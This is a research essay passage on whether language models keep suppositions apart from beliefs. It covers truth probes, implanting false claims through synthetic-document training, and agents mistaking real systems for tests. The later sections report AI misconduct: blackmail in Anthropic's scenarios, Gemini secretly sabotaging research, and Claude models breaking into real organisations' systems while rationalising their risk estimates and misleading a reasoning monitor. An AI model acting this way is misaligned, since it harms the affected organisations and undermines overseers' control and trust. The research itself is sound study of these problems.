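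The probe reads activations after the answer has appeared, so these results do not show that the activations cause the model's answers. In a separate experiment, the researchers changed activations just before the answer, in a direction that normally makes Gemma more likely to answer "yes". After the chakra conversation, this change made Gemma more likely to answer "no" to chakra questions, but after the consciousness conversation the change had its usual effect. An intervention designed for short prompts can therefore have the opposite of its intended effect in a long conversation.

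### Whether the model changed its mind

Gemma may have temporarily changed its beliefs during the conversation. Its answers and activations changed together, and belief in the functional sense is whatever guides a system's answers by default. The two-sided argument is evidence against this interpretation, because if a person argued both sides of a question in turn, we would not conclude that she changed her mind every time she spoke. The comparison is weaker for a language model, whose beliefs may really shift that quickly with its context.

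Lampinen and colleagues favour Shanahan's earlier role-play account, on which the model's activations adapt to the role it is playing while its knowledge stays the same. If Gemma still knew the facts about chakras while it played a believer, a probe that measured its knowledge should have given the same reading as before. On this account, the probe must have measured something else, such as what is true *for the character*. Training the probe on opposite day ruled out only the possibility that it detected whether an answer followed that instruction.

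Other experiments suggest that probes often measure the wrong thing. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight existing probes for truth, lying or deception on Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B. They asked the models to play characters such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a loyal Party member from Orwell's *1984*, and collected 8,916 answers, some in character and some from the ordinary assistant. They defined a model's *default belief* as what its ordinary assistant character consistently says when it has no incentive to lie.

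In the basic data, every false answer and no true answer came with a character's instructions, so a probe could score perfectly by detecting the instructions. When the researchers prevented this by placing both the true and the false answer after the same character's instructions, many of the probes failed.

Three further tests set truth against something that usually accompanies it. In one, the model had to add 7 and 6 and give the answer in square brackets, and the probe compared "(13)" with "[11]". A probe that rates "[11]" as more truthful is detecting whether an answer follows instructions. Another test set the true answer against a more likely one, and the third set it against what a character privately believed. Each of the eight probes failed at least one test. A new probe, trained on simple facts that included answers that conflicted with instructions, passed all three and was the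 best at separating true from false answers given in character.

This supports the view that knowledge can survive role play. While these models answered as flat-earthers, their activations still contained information about how the ordinary assistant would answer. However, a probe can detect information that the model does not use. The roles also came from short instructions such as "You are a staunch flat-earther", followed by a single question, whereas Lampinen's effect built up over a conversation. Since both groups used Gemma 3 27B, researchers could apply the new probe to the chakra conversation. If its reading stayed the same, the older probe was probably following the role. If it reversed too, a change of belief would become more plausible.

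Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, also found that truth readings hold fairly steady when a prompt assigns a role. They prompted Llama 3.3 70B to play historical figures such as Charles Darwin, and compared false statements the figure would have accepted with false statements the figure would have rejected. Darwin, for example, would have accepted that a substance called the luminiferous aether transmits light. Llama identified itself as the assigned figure every time, but its activations changed little on a scale from typical false statements to typical true ones.

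The role still had some effect on the probe's scores. Across all 15 historical roles, the scores fell less for falsehoods the figure would have believed than for those he would have rejected. Sturgeon and colleagues add that the probe might be detecting how coherent or likely a statement is, which could also explain this difference, because a claim about the aether fits a conversation with Darwin.

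These results differ from Lampinen's, perhaps because an instruction to play Darwin makes the role explicit, while the chakra conversation leads into one gradually. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because the truth readings also changed little when Sturgeon and colleagues suggested roles without naming them, by giving the model up to 32 questions and answers about a person's life. Those questions were about biography, however, whereas the replies in Lampinen's conversations already contained the kind of claim that the probe later tested. A model may stay consistent with its earlier assertions even when it would not adopt a character's beliefs.

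The evidence therefore favours the view that models keep their knowledge intact while playing short, explicit roles. It is unclear whether they also do so in long conversations. Even if the knowledge was still in Gemma's activations, a user who asked it about chakras at the end of that conversation would have received false information.

### Whether models separate saying from believing

A model could treat its own earlier replies as part of a role only if it had some grasp of the difference between saying a sentence and believing it. A puzzle that the philosopher G. E. Moore described in 1942 offers a way to test this. "The bridge is closed, but I don't believe that it is" might well be true, since a bridge can close without the speaker knowing. But nobody can sensibly assert it, because the speaker would present herself as believing the first half and then deny believing it in the second.

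Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested 12 models on 200 sentences of this form by attributing each sentence to a speaker, Robin, and asking whether what she said made sense. On the whole, the models accepted Moore's sentences less often than ordinary ones but more often than outright contradictions, as people do. Rewording the sentences did not make the models accept them more often, so the models were not just recognising familiar wording.

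The researchers then had Robin read a statement aloud instead of asserting it. A teacher asks her to read the line on her worksheet, "The side gate is closed", and to add a comment of her own. She reads it and adds that she doesn't believe it. This makes sense because reading a sentence aloud does not commit the reader to it. With reasoning on, the models accepted the full sentence 53 percentage points more often when Robin read its first half aloud than when she asserted it. With reasoning off, the difference was 40 points. For an ordinary sentence, the classroom setting raised acceptance by only 6 points with reasoning on and 15 with it off. It also raised acceptance little when the half that Robin disbelieved was not the line on her worksheet. Most of the models therefore responded to whether Robin was reading the words or asserting them.

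The models may have reached their answers by recalling a rule. Zheng and colleagues asked each model how likely Robin would be to say the sentence in each of 12 situations. Separately, they asked which situations she might be in, given that she had said it. A consistent model would pick only situations in which it had judged that she might say it. But with reasoning on, the four model families also picked between 27% and 58% of the situations in which they had judged that she would not. The Qwen models and Claude Haiku 5.5 mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of their written reasoning. Written reasoning does not always reflect how a model reaches its answer, but these mentions and the inconsistency together suggest that the models relied more on familiarity with the puzzle than on an understanding of Robin.

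Someone who follows a recalled rule may go wrong in cases the rule does not cover, such as supposition. Moore's sentence is absurd to assert but sensible to suppose. The driver can suppose that the bridge is closed and that she doesn't believe it, and work out that she would drive as far as the barrier. Zheng and colleagues note that people can suppose such things, but they tested the contrast between asserting and reading aloud. Their questions also concern Robin's commitments, and a model could judge those correctly but still lose track of which of its own earlier replies it gave while playing a role.

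## What training on false or invented content does to a model's beliefs

When a user asks a model to suppose something, the word "suppose" is still in the context while the model answers. Training on the same text leaves only changes to the weights, which may preserve the claim but not the fact that it was a supposition.

### How training can drop a label

Synthetic document fine-tuning, like a model's first training on ordinary text, adjusts the weights to make each successive piece of a document more probable. For example, a document might open with a warning that its contents are false, then state that bakers heat the oven to 450°F for a cake (the usual temperature is 350°F). Before fine-tuning, the model might give "450" a probability of 5% at that point. The error is minus the natural logarithm of the probability, so it starts at −ln 0.05 ≈ 3.0. If fine-tuning raises the probability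 to 80%, the error falls to −ln 0.8 ≈ 0.2.

Two different changes to the weights would produce this improvement. The model could learn to predict "450" only after a warning of this kind, or whenever the subject is cakes. Both changes give the same error on the document, and if every document about cakes carries the warning, nothing in the training favours the narrower one. If someone later asks for a cake recipe without the warning, only the broader change would lead the model to predict "450".

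### How deeply a model believes an implanted claim

A model may repeat a claim without believing it in any further sense. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) therefore measured *belief depth*, which is how much an implanted claim works like something the model learned in ordinary training. They implanted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, usually one at a time, and sorted them into four classes by plausibility. The classes refer to the model's *knowledge cutoff*, the date when its original training text ends.

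| Class | Example | What the model already has against it |
|---|---|---|
| After the cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Nothing in its training text |
| Before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Reports of a recent event |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge |
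| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science |

The researchers compared three ways of implanting each claim. In the first, Anthropic's Claude wrote 20 persuasive prompts and the researchers kept the most effective one. The second, mechanistic editing, overwrites particular associations in the weights, such as the one between baking a cake and 350°F. In the third, synthetic document fine-tuning, a language model wrote 40,000 news articles, textbook passages and other documents set in a world where the claim was true. The researchers then trained Llama on these and 40,000 ordinary web pages.

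The first part of belief depth is *generality*, or whether the model uses the claim when nobody mentions it. A model that believes cakes bake at 450°F should write that temperature into the code for a smart oven and account for it when estimating a bakery's oven maintenance costs. Prompted and document-trained models both used claims this way, though less reliably when the claims were egregious, while edited models mostly did not.

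The second part is *robustness*. The researchers told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a text that agreed with the claim, and had Claude argue against the claim over four turns of conversation. Prompted models often gave up the claim. Document-trained models mostly kept it, and sometimes tried to persuade Claude, unless the claim was egregious. Their behaviour was also uneven. The model with the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, yet identified it as an error when asked to criticise a text.

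Prompted models reasoned with the claim and dropped it when challenged, as someone would treat a supposition. Slocum and colleagues also told the model that a claim was false and asked it to pretend otherwise. It answered ordinary questions as if the claim were true, but did badly on the same measure when told to examine its reasoning. This similarity is some evidence that the prompted models were only supposing the claim, but a person may also abandon a belief that rests on thin evidence. The prompted models had only one text in favour of the claim, and all their earlier training against it.

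In a test on Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before it answers, none of four ways of making it think longer consistently reduced its belief in the implanted claims. The model changed its position partway through its reasoning in 10% of cases or fewer. Slocum and colleagues point out that developers may not have trained models to question what they already believe, so a future model might do better.

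The third part of belief depth is *internal representation*. A truth probe trained on general knowledge classified most of the implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. It did the same for prompted models, although those models abandoned the claims when challenged. The probe can therefore classify a claim as true even when the model's acceptance of it is shallow and temporary. Factuality probes have a similar problem during conversations.

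To look harder for a difference, the researchers then implanted 20 false and 20 true claims together in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and trained probes to separate false statements from true ones. The true claims made it harder for a probe to succeed just by recognising that a claim came from synthetic documents. The probes caught most of the false claims but missed all those dated after the cutoff and three of the five about earlier events.

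A model may believe an implanted claim even if a probe can distinguish it from other claims. The researchers found that one probe relied partly on features that respond to hypothetical scenarios, so the model may represent some implanted claims somewhat like hypotheticals. The probe also relied on features that track how normal a text is, and the synthetic documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise. If the model treats these claims like any others when it answers, the difference is left over from training and does not mark whether the model believes or merely supposes them.

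### Warnings in the training documents

Slocum and colleagues tested whether a label still affects a model's beliefs after training by putting a warning at the top of every synthetic document. A short version said that the document was synthetic and was meant to make a model believe something false. A longer one also summarised the claim and identified the untrue parts. Both reduced belief in egregious claims but had little or no effect on belief in other claims. A more conspicuous note, which attributed the fake document to "Makebelievistan", was no more effective.

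When the researchers asked whether the documents were trustworthy, the models found these warnings and recognised that the contents were false. Other signs of unreliability also made little difference. Models learned claims about as well from documents that cited invented institutions as from documents that cited famous ones. Before training, the original Llama rated the documents on most topics as highly synthetic, but it still learned from them. This resembles Gilbert's claim that people accept a statement in the act of understanding it, though training that only improves prediction would be enough to produce the result.

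Training did not implant the false claims when the researchers replaced the documents with conversations and began each with an instruction that set out the claims, called them false and told the model to pretend they were true. When they removed the instruction after training, the model no longer held the claims. Neither the conversation format nor the instruction to pretend was enough by itself. Conversations without any warning could implant claims as well as documents did, and conversations with just a warning protected the model only from egregious claims. Placing the instruction to pretend above documents lowered belief but did not fully prevent it.

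Slocum and colleagues think that the training changed a part of the model that plays roles and left its ordinary truth-telling alone. But the training may have changed the model little, because the instruction contained the whole false story and a model that follows instructions could produce most of each reply from it. If the model already gives "450" a probability of 80%, the remaining error is small and the weights need not change much. This could also explain why the protection was weaker for documents, where the model may not treat the opening lines as an instruction. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by leaving the false story out of the instruction and telling the model only to pretend that whatever follows is true.

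### Training a model to believe whatever stands in a tag

A label can also mark a claim as something to believe rather than suppose. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Ananya Sutradhar and Fabien Roger tried to train a single model, Qwen3-8B, to treat any claim inside a certain tag in its prompt as its own knowledge. Each training example opened with a false claim in the tag, followed by a document written as though the claim were true. The training covered up to ten thousand claims, and they then tested the model on claims it had never seen.

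The training mix also contained ordinary questions, paired with the original model's answers, in which the tag was missing, empty or held an irrelevant claim. These examples pushed the model toward the narrower of the two changes in the cake example. When Sutradhar and Roger trained models on the tagged documents alone, the false claims appeared in answers to prompts without the tag. Their measure of this leakage was 0.56 at the lowest learning rate (which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights) and 0.77 at the highest they tried. A model can therefore learn to use the false claims only when the tag is present, but its training has to include examples of how to answer without the tag.

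On simple questions about claims absent from the training documents, the *belief rate* rose from 0.09 for the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 claims. Each further tenfold increase added about 0.1, bringing the rate to 0.86 after 10,000 claims. The model must therefore have learned a general way of treating the tag. The training and test claims came from the same generator, but the rate also rose on claims from two public datasets, from about 0.16 with 100 training claims to about 0.6 with 4,000.

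The belief rate counts only answers that act on the claim without citing the tag or the prompt as its source. The original model often went along with a tagged claim but wrote something like "the provided facts say", which keeps the claim tied to its source, much as a scope tag does in Cosmides and Tooby's account. After training, the model was more likely to present the claim as a memory. Given a tag stating that Bill Gates founded Apple in 1995, and asked how old the company was, it reasoned that it remembered the founding in 1995 and calculated an age of 28. (There is some doubt about the exact rates. An appendix gives about 0.54 after 100 claims for answers that do not cite the prompt, lower than the headline 0.65.)

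Citing a source is only a rough sign that the speaker doesn't believe the claim. The driver who says "the radio says the bridge is closed" believes it is closed and mentions the radio because that is how she knows. The trained models cited the prompt most when the claim concerned events after the knowledge cutoff, and a careful speaker would also cite her source for news she had learned only from the document in front of her. Citation is more informative for a claim such as Apple's founding date, where the model has other information and would need a reason to defer to the prompt.

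Results on other tests were mixed. On questions that required reasoning from a claim but didn't state it, the trained model did nearly as well as models trained on documents about that one claim, but it abandoned the claim more easily than they did under pressure. After a user insisted twice that the claim was wrong, it still held the claim in 47% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model. After similar training, the larger Qwen3.6-27B acted on about 90% of the unseen claims, but it did so without citing the prompt in at most 20% of cases. Sutradhar and Roger conclude that it was mostly following the tag.

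### What the falsity readout can detect

Sutradhar and Roger also examined activations, since a model might follow a claim while representing it as false. They used a *Jacobian lens*, which translates activations partway through the network into the words they push the model towards. At each point, they took the ten strongest words and counted those with meanings such as "false", "wrong" or "mistaken", in English or Chinese. The table gives average counts just after the model has read the tag.

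| Model | Claim in the tag | Falsity words in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| Trained on documents about one false claim | The claim it was trained on | 0.006 |
| Trained on documents about one false claim | Another false claim | 0.324 |
| Trained on tagged documents | True | 0.010 |
| Trained on tagged documents | False | 0.013 |

The original model represented false claims as false, but the model trained on tagged documents did not. Refitting the lens to each trained model gave the same result, so the difference did not arise merely because a lens built for the original model failed to work on the trained models' activations.

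But the readout also fell outside the tag. For a separate set of false statements placed in the prompt with no tag, the average count fell from 1.74 in the original model to between 0.31 and 0.34 in the trained ones. Inside the tag, it fell from 1.46 to almost zero. So the training reduced signs of falsity for prompt text in general, in addition to having an effect specific to the tag.

A low count of falsity words also doesn't establish belief. Someone planning a detour on the supposition that a bridge is closed need not keep thinking "but the bridge is really open", and a model could likewise reason from a supposition without any falsity words appearing in the readout. A low count is good evidence that the trained model isn't internally rejecting each claim while answering as if it were true, but it doesn't distinguish a model that has accepted a claim from one that no longer evaluates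 whether it is true.

### Rewarding a model for not citing its source

Sutradhar and Roger next used reinforcement learning to discourage citation. Another language model read each response, including the written reasoning, and gave a reward of 1 if the response treated the false claim as true and never named the tag or prompt as the source, and 0 otherwise. The models cited the tag or prompt less often, and on some tests their belief rate matched that of models trained on a single claim.

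A model can earn this reward by coming to believe the claim, or by going along with it as before but not mentioning where it came from. Before the reward, silence about the prompt was some evidence that the model treated the claim as its own, but it is much weaker evidence afterwards because the training selects for silence directly. In one failed run with a higher learning rate, the model reached a belief rate of 1.0 while writing almost no reasoning.

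Tests that the reward did not target are more useful here, and they showed no clear deepening. The share of conversations in which the model held its claim through two rebuttals rose from 47% to 55%. The model did slightly worse than before on questions based on the true fact, where it had to contradict the user. The falsity readout was already close to zero before the reward, so it could not show any further change.

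### Whether the line between real and invented things blurs

Training on false or invented content might also weaken a model's ability to tell real things from invented ones, even when the training documents mention neither. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, call this *reality drift* and measure it with unfinished sentences such as "Is Tavoxidine real or fictional? It is". They compare the probability of "real" as the next word with that of "fictional". If "real" gets 30% and "fictional" gets 10%, the score is 30 / (30 + 10), or 75%. They average the score over several wordings, then subtract the average for unreal things from the average for real ones. A gap of 100 points would be perfect separation, and 0 would be none.

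They applied the measure to models that researchers had trained to have hidden habits, such as promoting themselves. The training documents were invented texts, such as company messages and news articles, that described the habit. In Qwen3-14B, the average score for the Tyrell Corporation, the company in *Blade Runner*, rose from 3% to 53%, and the score for Harry Potter rose from 1% to 55%. Sutradhar and Roger used the same kind of question on their own models. The table gives the gaps from both papers in points out of 100.

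| Model and training | Real things vs known fiction | Real things vs newly invented things |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, original | 84.8 | 87.4 |
| Qwen3-14B, documents about a habit | 38.6 | 31.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, original | 86.5 | 78.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, documents about a habit | 50.3 | 22.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, original | 99.2 | 93.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, documents about one false claim | 92.5 | 62.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, tagged documents about many claims | 98.5 | 84.2 |

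The two papers used different wordings and different lists of things, so their gaps are not strictly comparable in size. Within each paper, training reduced every gap. Qwen3-8B's average score for invented things, such as a mineral called orrenite, rose from 0.8% to 34.3% after training on a single false claim, and to 11.6% after training on tagged documents. The model still recognised real things. The content of the documents about habits is probably why they did more damage than documents about false claims, since Nutter and colleagues found a smaller fall on Qwen3-14B, from 87.3 to 67.4, when they trained it separately on each of five false claims.

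A smaller gap could partly reflect a new preference for the word "real". Subtracting the two averages is meant to cancel such a preference, but real things already score close to 100, so the preference would mostly raise the scores of invented things. Nutter and colleagues therefore also trained probes on unrelated true and false statements and applied them to statements that a thing exists. On Qwen3-14B, the gap between real and newly invented things fell from 30.0 to 9.7 points, so the model's activations had changed as well as its choice of word. This gap shrank mainly because the score for real things fell, from 76% to 60%, whereas the gap measured from the model's sentences had shrunk because invented things scored higher.

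A tag helped here too. When Nutter and colleagues put a meaningless tag before every document and then tested Qwen3-14B without it, scores fell from 51.7% to 25.7% for known fiction and from 58.8% to 27.7% for newly invented things. But the trained habit also weakened, by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. The model had apparently learned to associate some of the documents' content with the tag, including content the researchers wanted it to use everywhere.

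Timing also mattered. Developers first train a model to predict text, then train it to act as an assistant, a stage called *post-training*. Researchers usually train on synthetic documents after post-training. Nutter and colleagues instead trained the earlier text-predicting model on the documents and added the resulting change in weights to the finished assistant, a method they call *grafting*. With grafting, the gap between real and newly invented things was 69.7 points for Qwen3-14B and 66.1 for Llama, far closer to the original models' gaps.

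They also ran the full sequence on Qwen3-14B, training it on the documents and then giving it a modest amount of post-training. Its average score for newly invented things was only 5 points higher than that of a comparison model trained on ordinary text instead of the documents. It expressed the intended habit, a concern for animal welfare, less strongly than the models trained in the other two ways. Yet it was just as sure as those models that the invented companies and people in its training documents were real, scoring about 94% against the comparison model's 53%. A model can thus believe particular inventions are real and still recognise that others are invented.

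## When a system takes a real situation for a hypothetical one

A system can also make the opposite mistake and treat something actual as an exercise, a story or a test. Suppose the driver's town practises closing the bridge every spring. One morning she finds the barrier down, remembers the drill and steers round it. She sees the barrier and knows what a closed bridge means, but she thinks this closure is only a drill. She has given an actual content the kind of status mark that a supposed content loses in carry-over, so it doesn't trigger the processes that would normally make her stop.

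### Why AI agents are exposed to the mistake

An AI agent is a language model that can act, for example by running programs or sending emails. It learns about its task mainly from text, such as its instructions and the output of the programs it runs. The designer of a simulation can produce the same text that a real computer would. A person in a fire drill can sniff for smoke, but an agent's checks usually return only more text, which could also be simulated.

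Developers also train agents largely on simulated tasks, using reinforcement learning, so an agent that assumes its task is simulated has usually been right. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that all models keep some internal distinction between evaluation and ordinary use, but this does not show that they can tell the two apart correctly in a new case.

A model that takes a situation for a test may behave better because it thinks someone is checking, or worse because it thinks its actions will have no real consequences (*EvalDetectBench*, 2026).

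### Sorting runs by what the model said

In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues gave models control of a fictional company's email. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive was having an affair and was about to shut it down, and many models threatened to expose him. In one version, the researchers told Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test or in real use, then sorted the runs by the conclusion in its written reasoning. Among runs with a clear conclusion, the model blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of those it called real and 6.5% of those it called a test.

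Opus 4 behaved better when it said it was being tested, which is the reverse of the driver's error. But the comparison does not show that this conclusion caused the difference, because the researchers did not assign runs to the two groups. Each run's group depended on which conclusion Opus 4 wrote, and whatever led to that conclusion may also have affected whether it chose blackmail. For example, in runs where it noticed how contrived the emails were, it may also have reasoned more carefully about everything else.

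A year later, the difference had almost disappeared in a new scenario. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) cast models as research agents at an AI company that was about to run an experiment the agent had objected to. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the work in 11 of 20 runs, while eleven other models did so in only one of their 220 combined runs. In 12 of its runs, Gemini said it might be in a test. It sabotaged the work in 7 of those 12 and in 4 of the other 8. One fewer case of sabotage among the 12 would have made the two rates equal.

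The original comparison is hard to repeat on newer models because they rarely attempt blackmail in that scenario. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 never attempted it in Anthropic's tests, whereas Opus 4 had in up to 96% of cases. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) describes a small replication of the blackmail scenario and a corporate espionage scenario, with no harmful action in 48 runs. Models may now recognise these published scenarios, and the paper calls for harder and less public ones.

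Researchers can get better evidence of whether taking a situation for a test changes a model's behaviour by telling the model that it is being tested. *Value Leakage* (2026), which examined how models' own values bias their answers, reran an experiment with a sentence before each prompt saying that the prompt was part of an evaluation designed to test the model's behaviour. Almost all the models became less biased and more often mentioned being tested. The added sentence therefore changed their behaviour, though perhaps partly by hinting that someone would judge the answers.

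### What the agents in the 2026 incidents took their targets to be

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity tests. Each test required the model to get into a fictional company's machine and find hidden information. The prompt said the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explained that Claude had believed the real systems were part of the simulation. It added that such tests often include realistic details, so a model could not clearly tell from a realistic target that it had left the exercise.

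In a later assessment, Anthropic added a fourth incident and withdrew its claim about what the models had believed, because that claim had relied only on what the models said. The researchers had since edited the records of the first three incidents and replayed them from various points to see what changed the models' behaviour.

| Model | What it said its targets were | What made it hold back in replays |
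|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Parts of a simulated internet | A flat statement that the system was real, but not mere signs of it |
| An internal research model | Other contestants' targets inside a copy of the internet, until it recognised a real company | A statement in its own reasoning that the target was real |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company that was part of the exercise | Signs that it had no permission, but not further evidence that the company was real |
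| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Machines connected with the exercise | Not tested |

Mythos 5 published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed, and it mistook the scanners that installed it for scripted characters. Anthropic later showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of output from the incident on its own, and the copies classified 79% of the pieces as coming from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly identified the systems as real in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. It could therefore recognise the evidence but seldom did so during its task.

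Mythos 5's doubts made little difference to its actions. The researchers replayed the moment when it was about to commit to its plan, adding signs that the system was real. In 88% of replays, up from about 11%, it wrote that the target might be real, yet it still went ahead about 45% of the time. If Mythos 5 had been acting on a belief that the internet was simulated, weakening that belief should have changed what it did.

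Mythos 5 may have continued just because it was already in the middle of the work. A reminder to stay within the task stopped it in 90% of replays when nothing came after the reminder, but in only 40% when three turns of its own work followed. Or it may have been willing to stop only if it was nearly certain that a target was real. The reports do not establish what it believed. In follow-up questions, it admitted possible harm 27% of the time when told that no operator would read the answer, and 13% of the time otherwise. Tools for reading activations found signs of "real" in 19% of the steps where it wrote that things were simulated, but Anthropic considers this weak evidence because such tools can produce false readings.

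The internal research model seems a clearer case of mistaking a real situation for a hypothetical one. It ran tests to check whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was inside a complete copy. It stopped attacking one organisation when it recognised the company's name. This may have been luck, because it stopped in only 5.5% of replays from that point. It never stopped when the researchers replaced the name with an invented one, so the real name did have some effect.

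Opus 4.7 knew that its target was real. When asked whether the company really existed, it said yes 89% of the time, but it also said 75% of the time that it had permission to access the system. It seems to have thought the company had probably agreed to take part. Calling something an exercise can mean that it isn't real or that everyone involved has consented, and an agent can be wrong about either.

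As far as investigators could tell, OpenAI's agents made neither mistake when they attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test in the same month. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that agents often acknowledged that the attack was outside their task. The investigators saw no agent decide that the attack was an intended part of the test.

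Anthropic found no single cause in training for its models' slanted reasoning. The problem appeared in some reinforcement learning runs but did not become more common as training went on. This is evidence against the simple explanation that simulated tasks reward the mistake, though such tasks may still lead a model to expect simulations. Slanted reasoning can also mislead other systems. A monitor that reads models' reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning misled the monitor into treating the environment as simulated. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, has agreed to investigate all four incidents.

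### How small the doubt has to be

In one follow-up, the researchers asked Mythos 5 how likely its target was to be real, and it answered 5%. When they asked why, given that, it was going ahead, it lowered the figure to 1% or 2% at most. It added that its next step, registering an account, was not itself the harmful act.

Suppose that treating a case as an exercise gains 1 if it is one and costs 1,000 if it is not, while stopping gains and costs nothing. If *p* is the probability that the case is real, the expected gain from going ahead is:

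(1 − *p*) × 1 − *p* × 1,000 = 1 − 1,001*p*

This is positive only if *p* is below 1/1,001, or just under 0.1%. At 5%, the agent should expect to lose about 49, and even at 1%, about 9.

The limit depends on the stakes. If the harm from a mistake were only 10, the limit would be 1/11, or about 9%, and an agent that put the probability at 5% could go ahead. Registering an account might be a mistake of that size. But several small steps can lead to a large harm, so the agent has to consider the effects of its whole plan as well as those of the next step.

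An agent might argue that its tasks are nearly always simulated. Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had broken into a real organisation's systems. If an agent took this rate as the chance that its own target was real, the odds would start at about 1 to 23,500, well below the limit of 1 to 1,000. But one observation 24 times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation would raise the odds above the limit. An agent can reasonably start by expecting a simulation, as long as it revises that expectation when the evidence points the other way.

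The system may also be able to ask someone whether the case is real. Suppose asking lowers the gain by 0.1 and always gets the right answer. If the probability that the case is real is 5%, the expected gain from asking first is 0.95 − 0.1 = 0.85, which is better than either stopping or going ahead without asking. Going ahead without asking is the best choice only if that probability is below 1 in 10,000.

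These calculations help only if the agent bases its estimate on the evidence, because an agent that adjusts its estimate to suit its plan can bring it below any limit. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 to justify going ahead, it lowered its estimate of the probability that the target was real, although they had given it no new reason to think that the target was simulated.

### Limiting actions without limiting thought

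One might object that a system that treats everything as real could not pretend and would be useless in tests. A mother who took every toy car crash for a real one, and called an ambulance, could not play cars with her son. Likewise, a model that refused to attack a fictional company could not show its developers how capable it was of such attacks.

An agent that is unsure whether a situation is real can limit its actions without limiting its reasoning. It can suppose that a network is simulated, work out a complete plan, and carry it out on the machines named in its instructions. It needs to avoid only actions that would do serious harm if the network were real. Its instructions therefore have to specify which machines it may use, and the prompts in the Claude incidents did not.

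It also helps to give the agent a way to end its task. In some replays, Anthropic told the internal research model that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. When its original target went down, the model always gave up within four turns. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task eight times, but the command to do so did not work.

Failing to act can do harm. An agent that monitors a chemical plant may leave a valve open if it mistakes a real leak alarm for a drill. If it treats the alarm as possibly real, it will shut the valve and perhaps lose an hour's production. The agent should therefore compare the results of acting and not acting, both if the alarm is real and if it is a drill.

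Some tests still depend on the model believing the situation is real, because researchers want to know what it would do if it were. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, one outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often. Researchers can try to make a model believe it isn't being tested, although the small models in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* often already acted as if staged situations were real. The problem would largely disappear if a model acted the same way in tests as in real situations. Anthropic's published principles for Claude, as quoted by Lynch and colleagues, call for "behaving consistently, whether or not you think you're being tested or observed".

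Anthropic's newer models do not yet meet this standard. Anthropic built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident in which the only solution lay outside the task's stated limits. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the results don't show whether these models would have stopped if the systems had been real.

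## How to test whether an AI system keeps hypotheticals separate

Imagine a travel assistant built on a language model that serves the driver's town. Its developer gives it a road map, the ferry timetable, a live traffic report and some tools for sending messages. This morning the traffic report lists the bridge as open. A user asks the assistant to suppose that the bridge is closed and to plan a trip to the hospital. The tests below check whether the assistant keeps the supposed closure separate from its model of the actual world. It could pass any of them for a reason unrelated to supposing, or fail because it misunderstood the question, so each test needs a comparison that rules out these explanations.

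### Asking about the real bridge

The simplest test comes after the planning, when the user says she has finished and asks how to get to the hospital today. The assistant passes if it sends her over the bridge. Questions that don't mention the bridge work best, because "Is the bridge closed?" may prompt the assistant to check the report. One of the false claims in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* was that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas. Sutradhar and Roger's indirect questions included how far above sea level Canada's capital is, and a request for a travel plan suited to the city's climate. The driver's neighbour could similarly ask when to leave for a nine o'clock appointment.

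A user might ask an assistant to plan a route as if the bridge were closed, then ask it for directions. If the assistant sends her to the ferry, it may have carried the closure over, or it may have treated her second question as part of the planning. The second explanation is unlikely if she gives a reason that applies only to today, such as an appointment this morning. If the assistant sends her over the bridge, it may never have used the supposition, so the developer also has to score whether the plan accounted for the closure.

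Answering questions about both situations is harder before the planning ends. The user switches unpredictably between the plan and this morning, asking which route is fastest or how busy the ferry is. The assistant passes if each answer fits the situation she asked about. Yes-or-no questions are a poor choice because an assistant could get them right by reversing its answers whenever she mentioned the plan. She should ask it to choose among several routes instead. Some questions should also have the same answer in both situations. The river's width is the same in both, for example, so an assistant that gives a different width for the plan is only changing its answer because she mentioned the plan.

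### Two plans, or a plan within a plan

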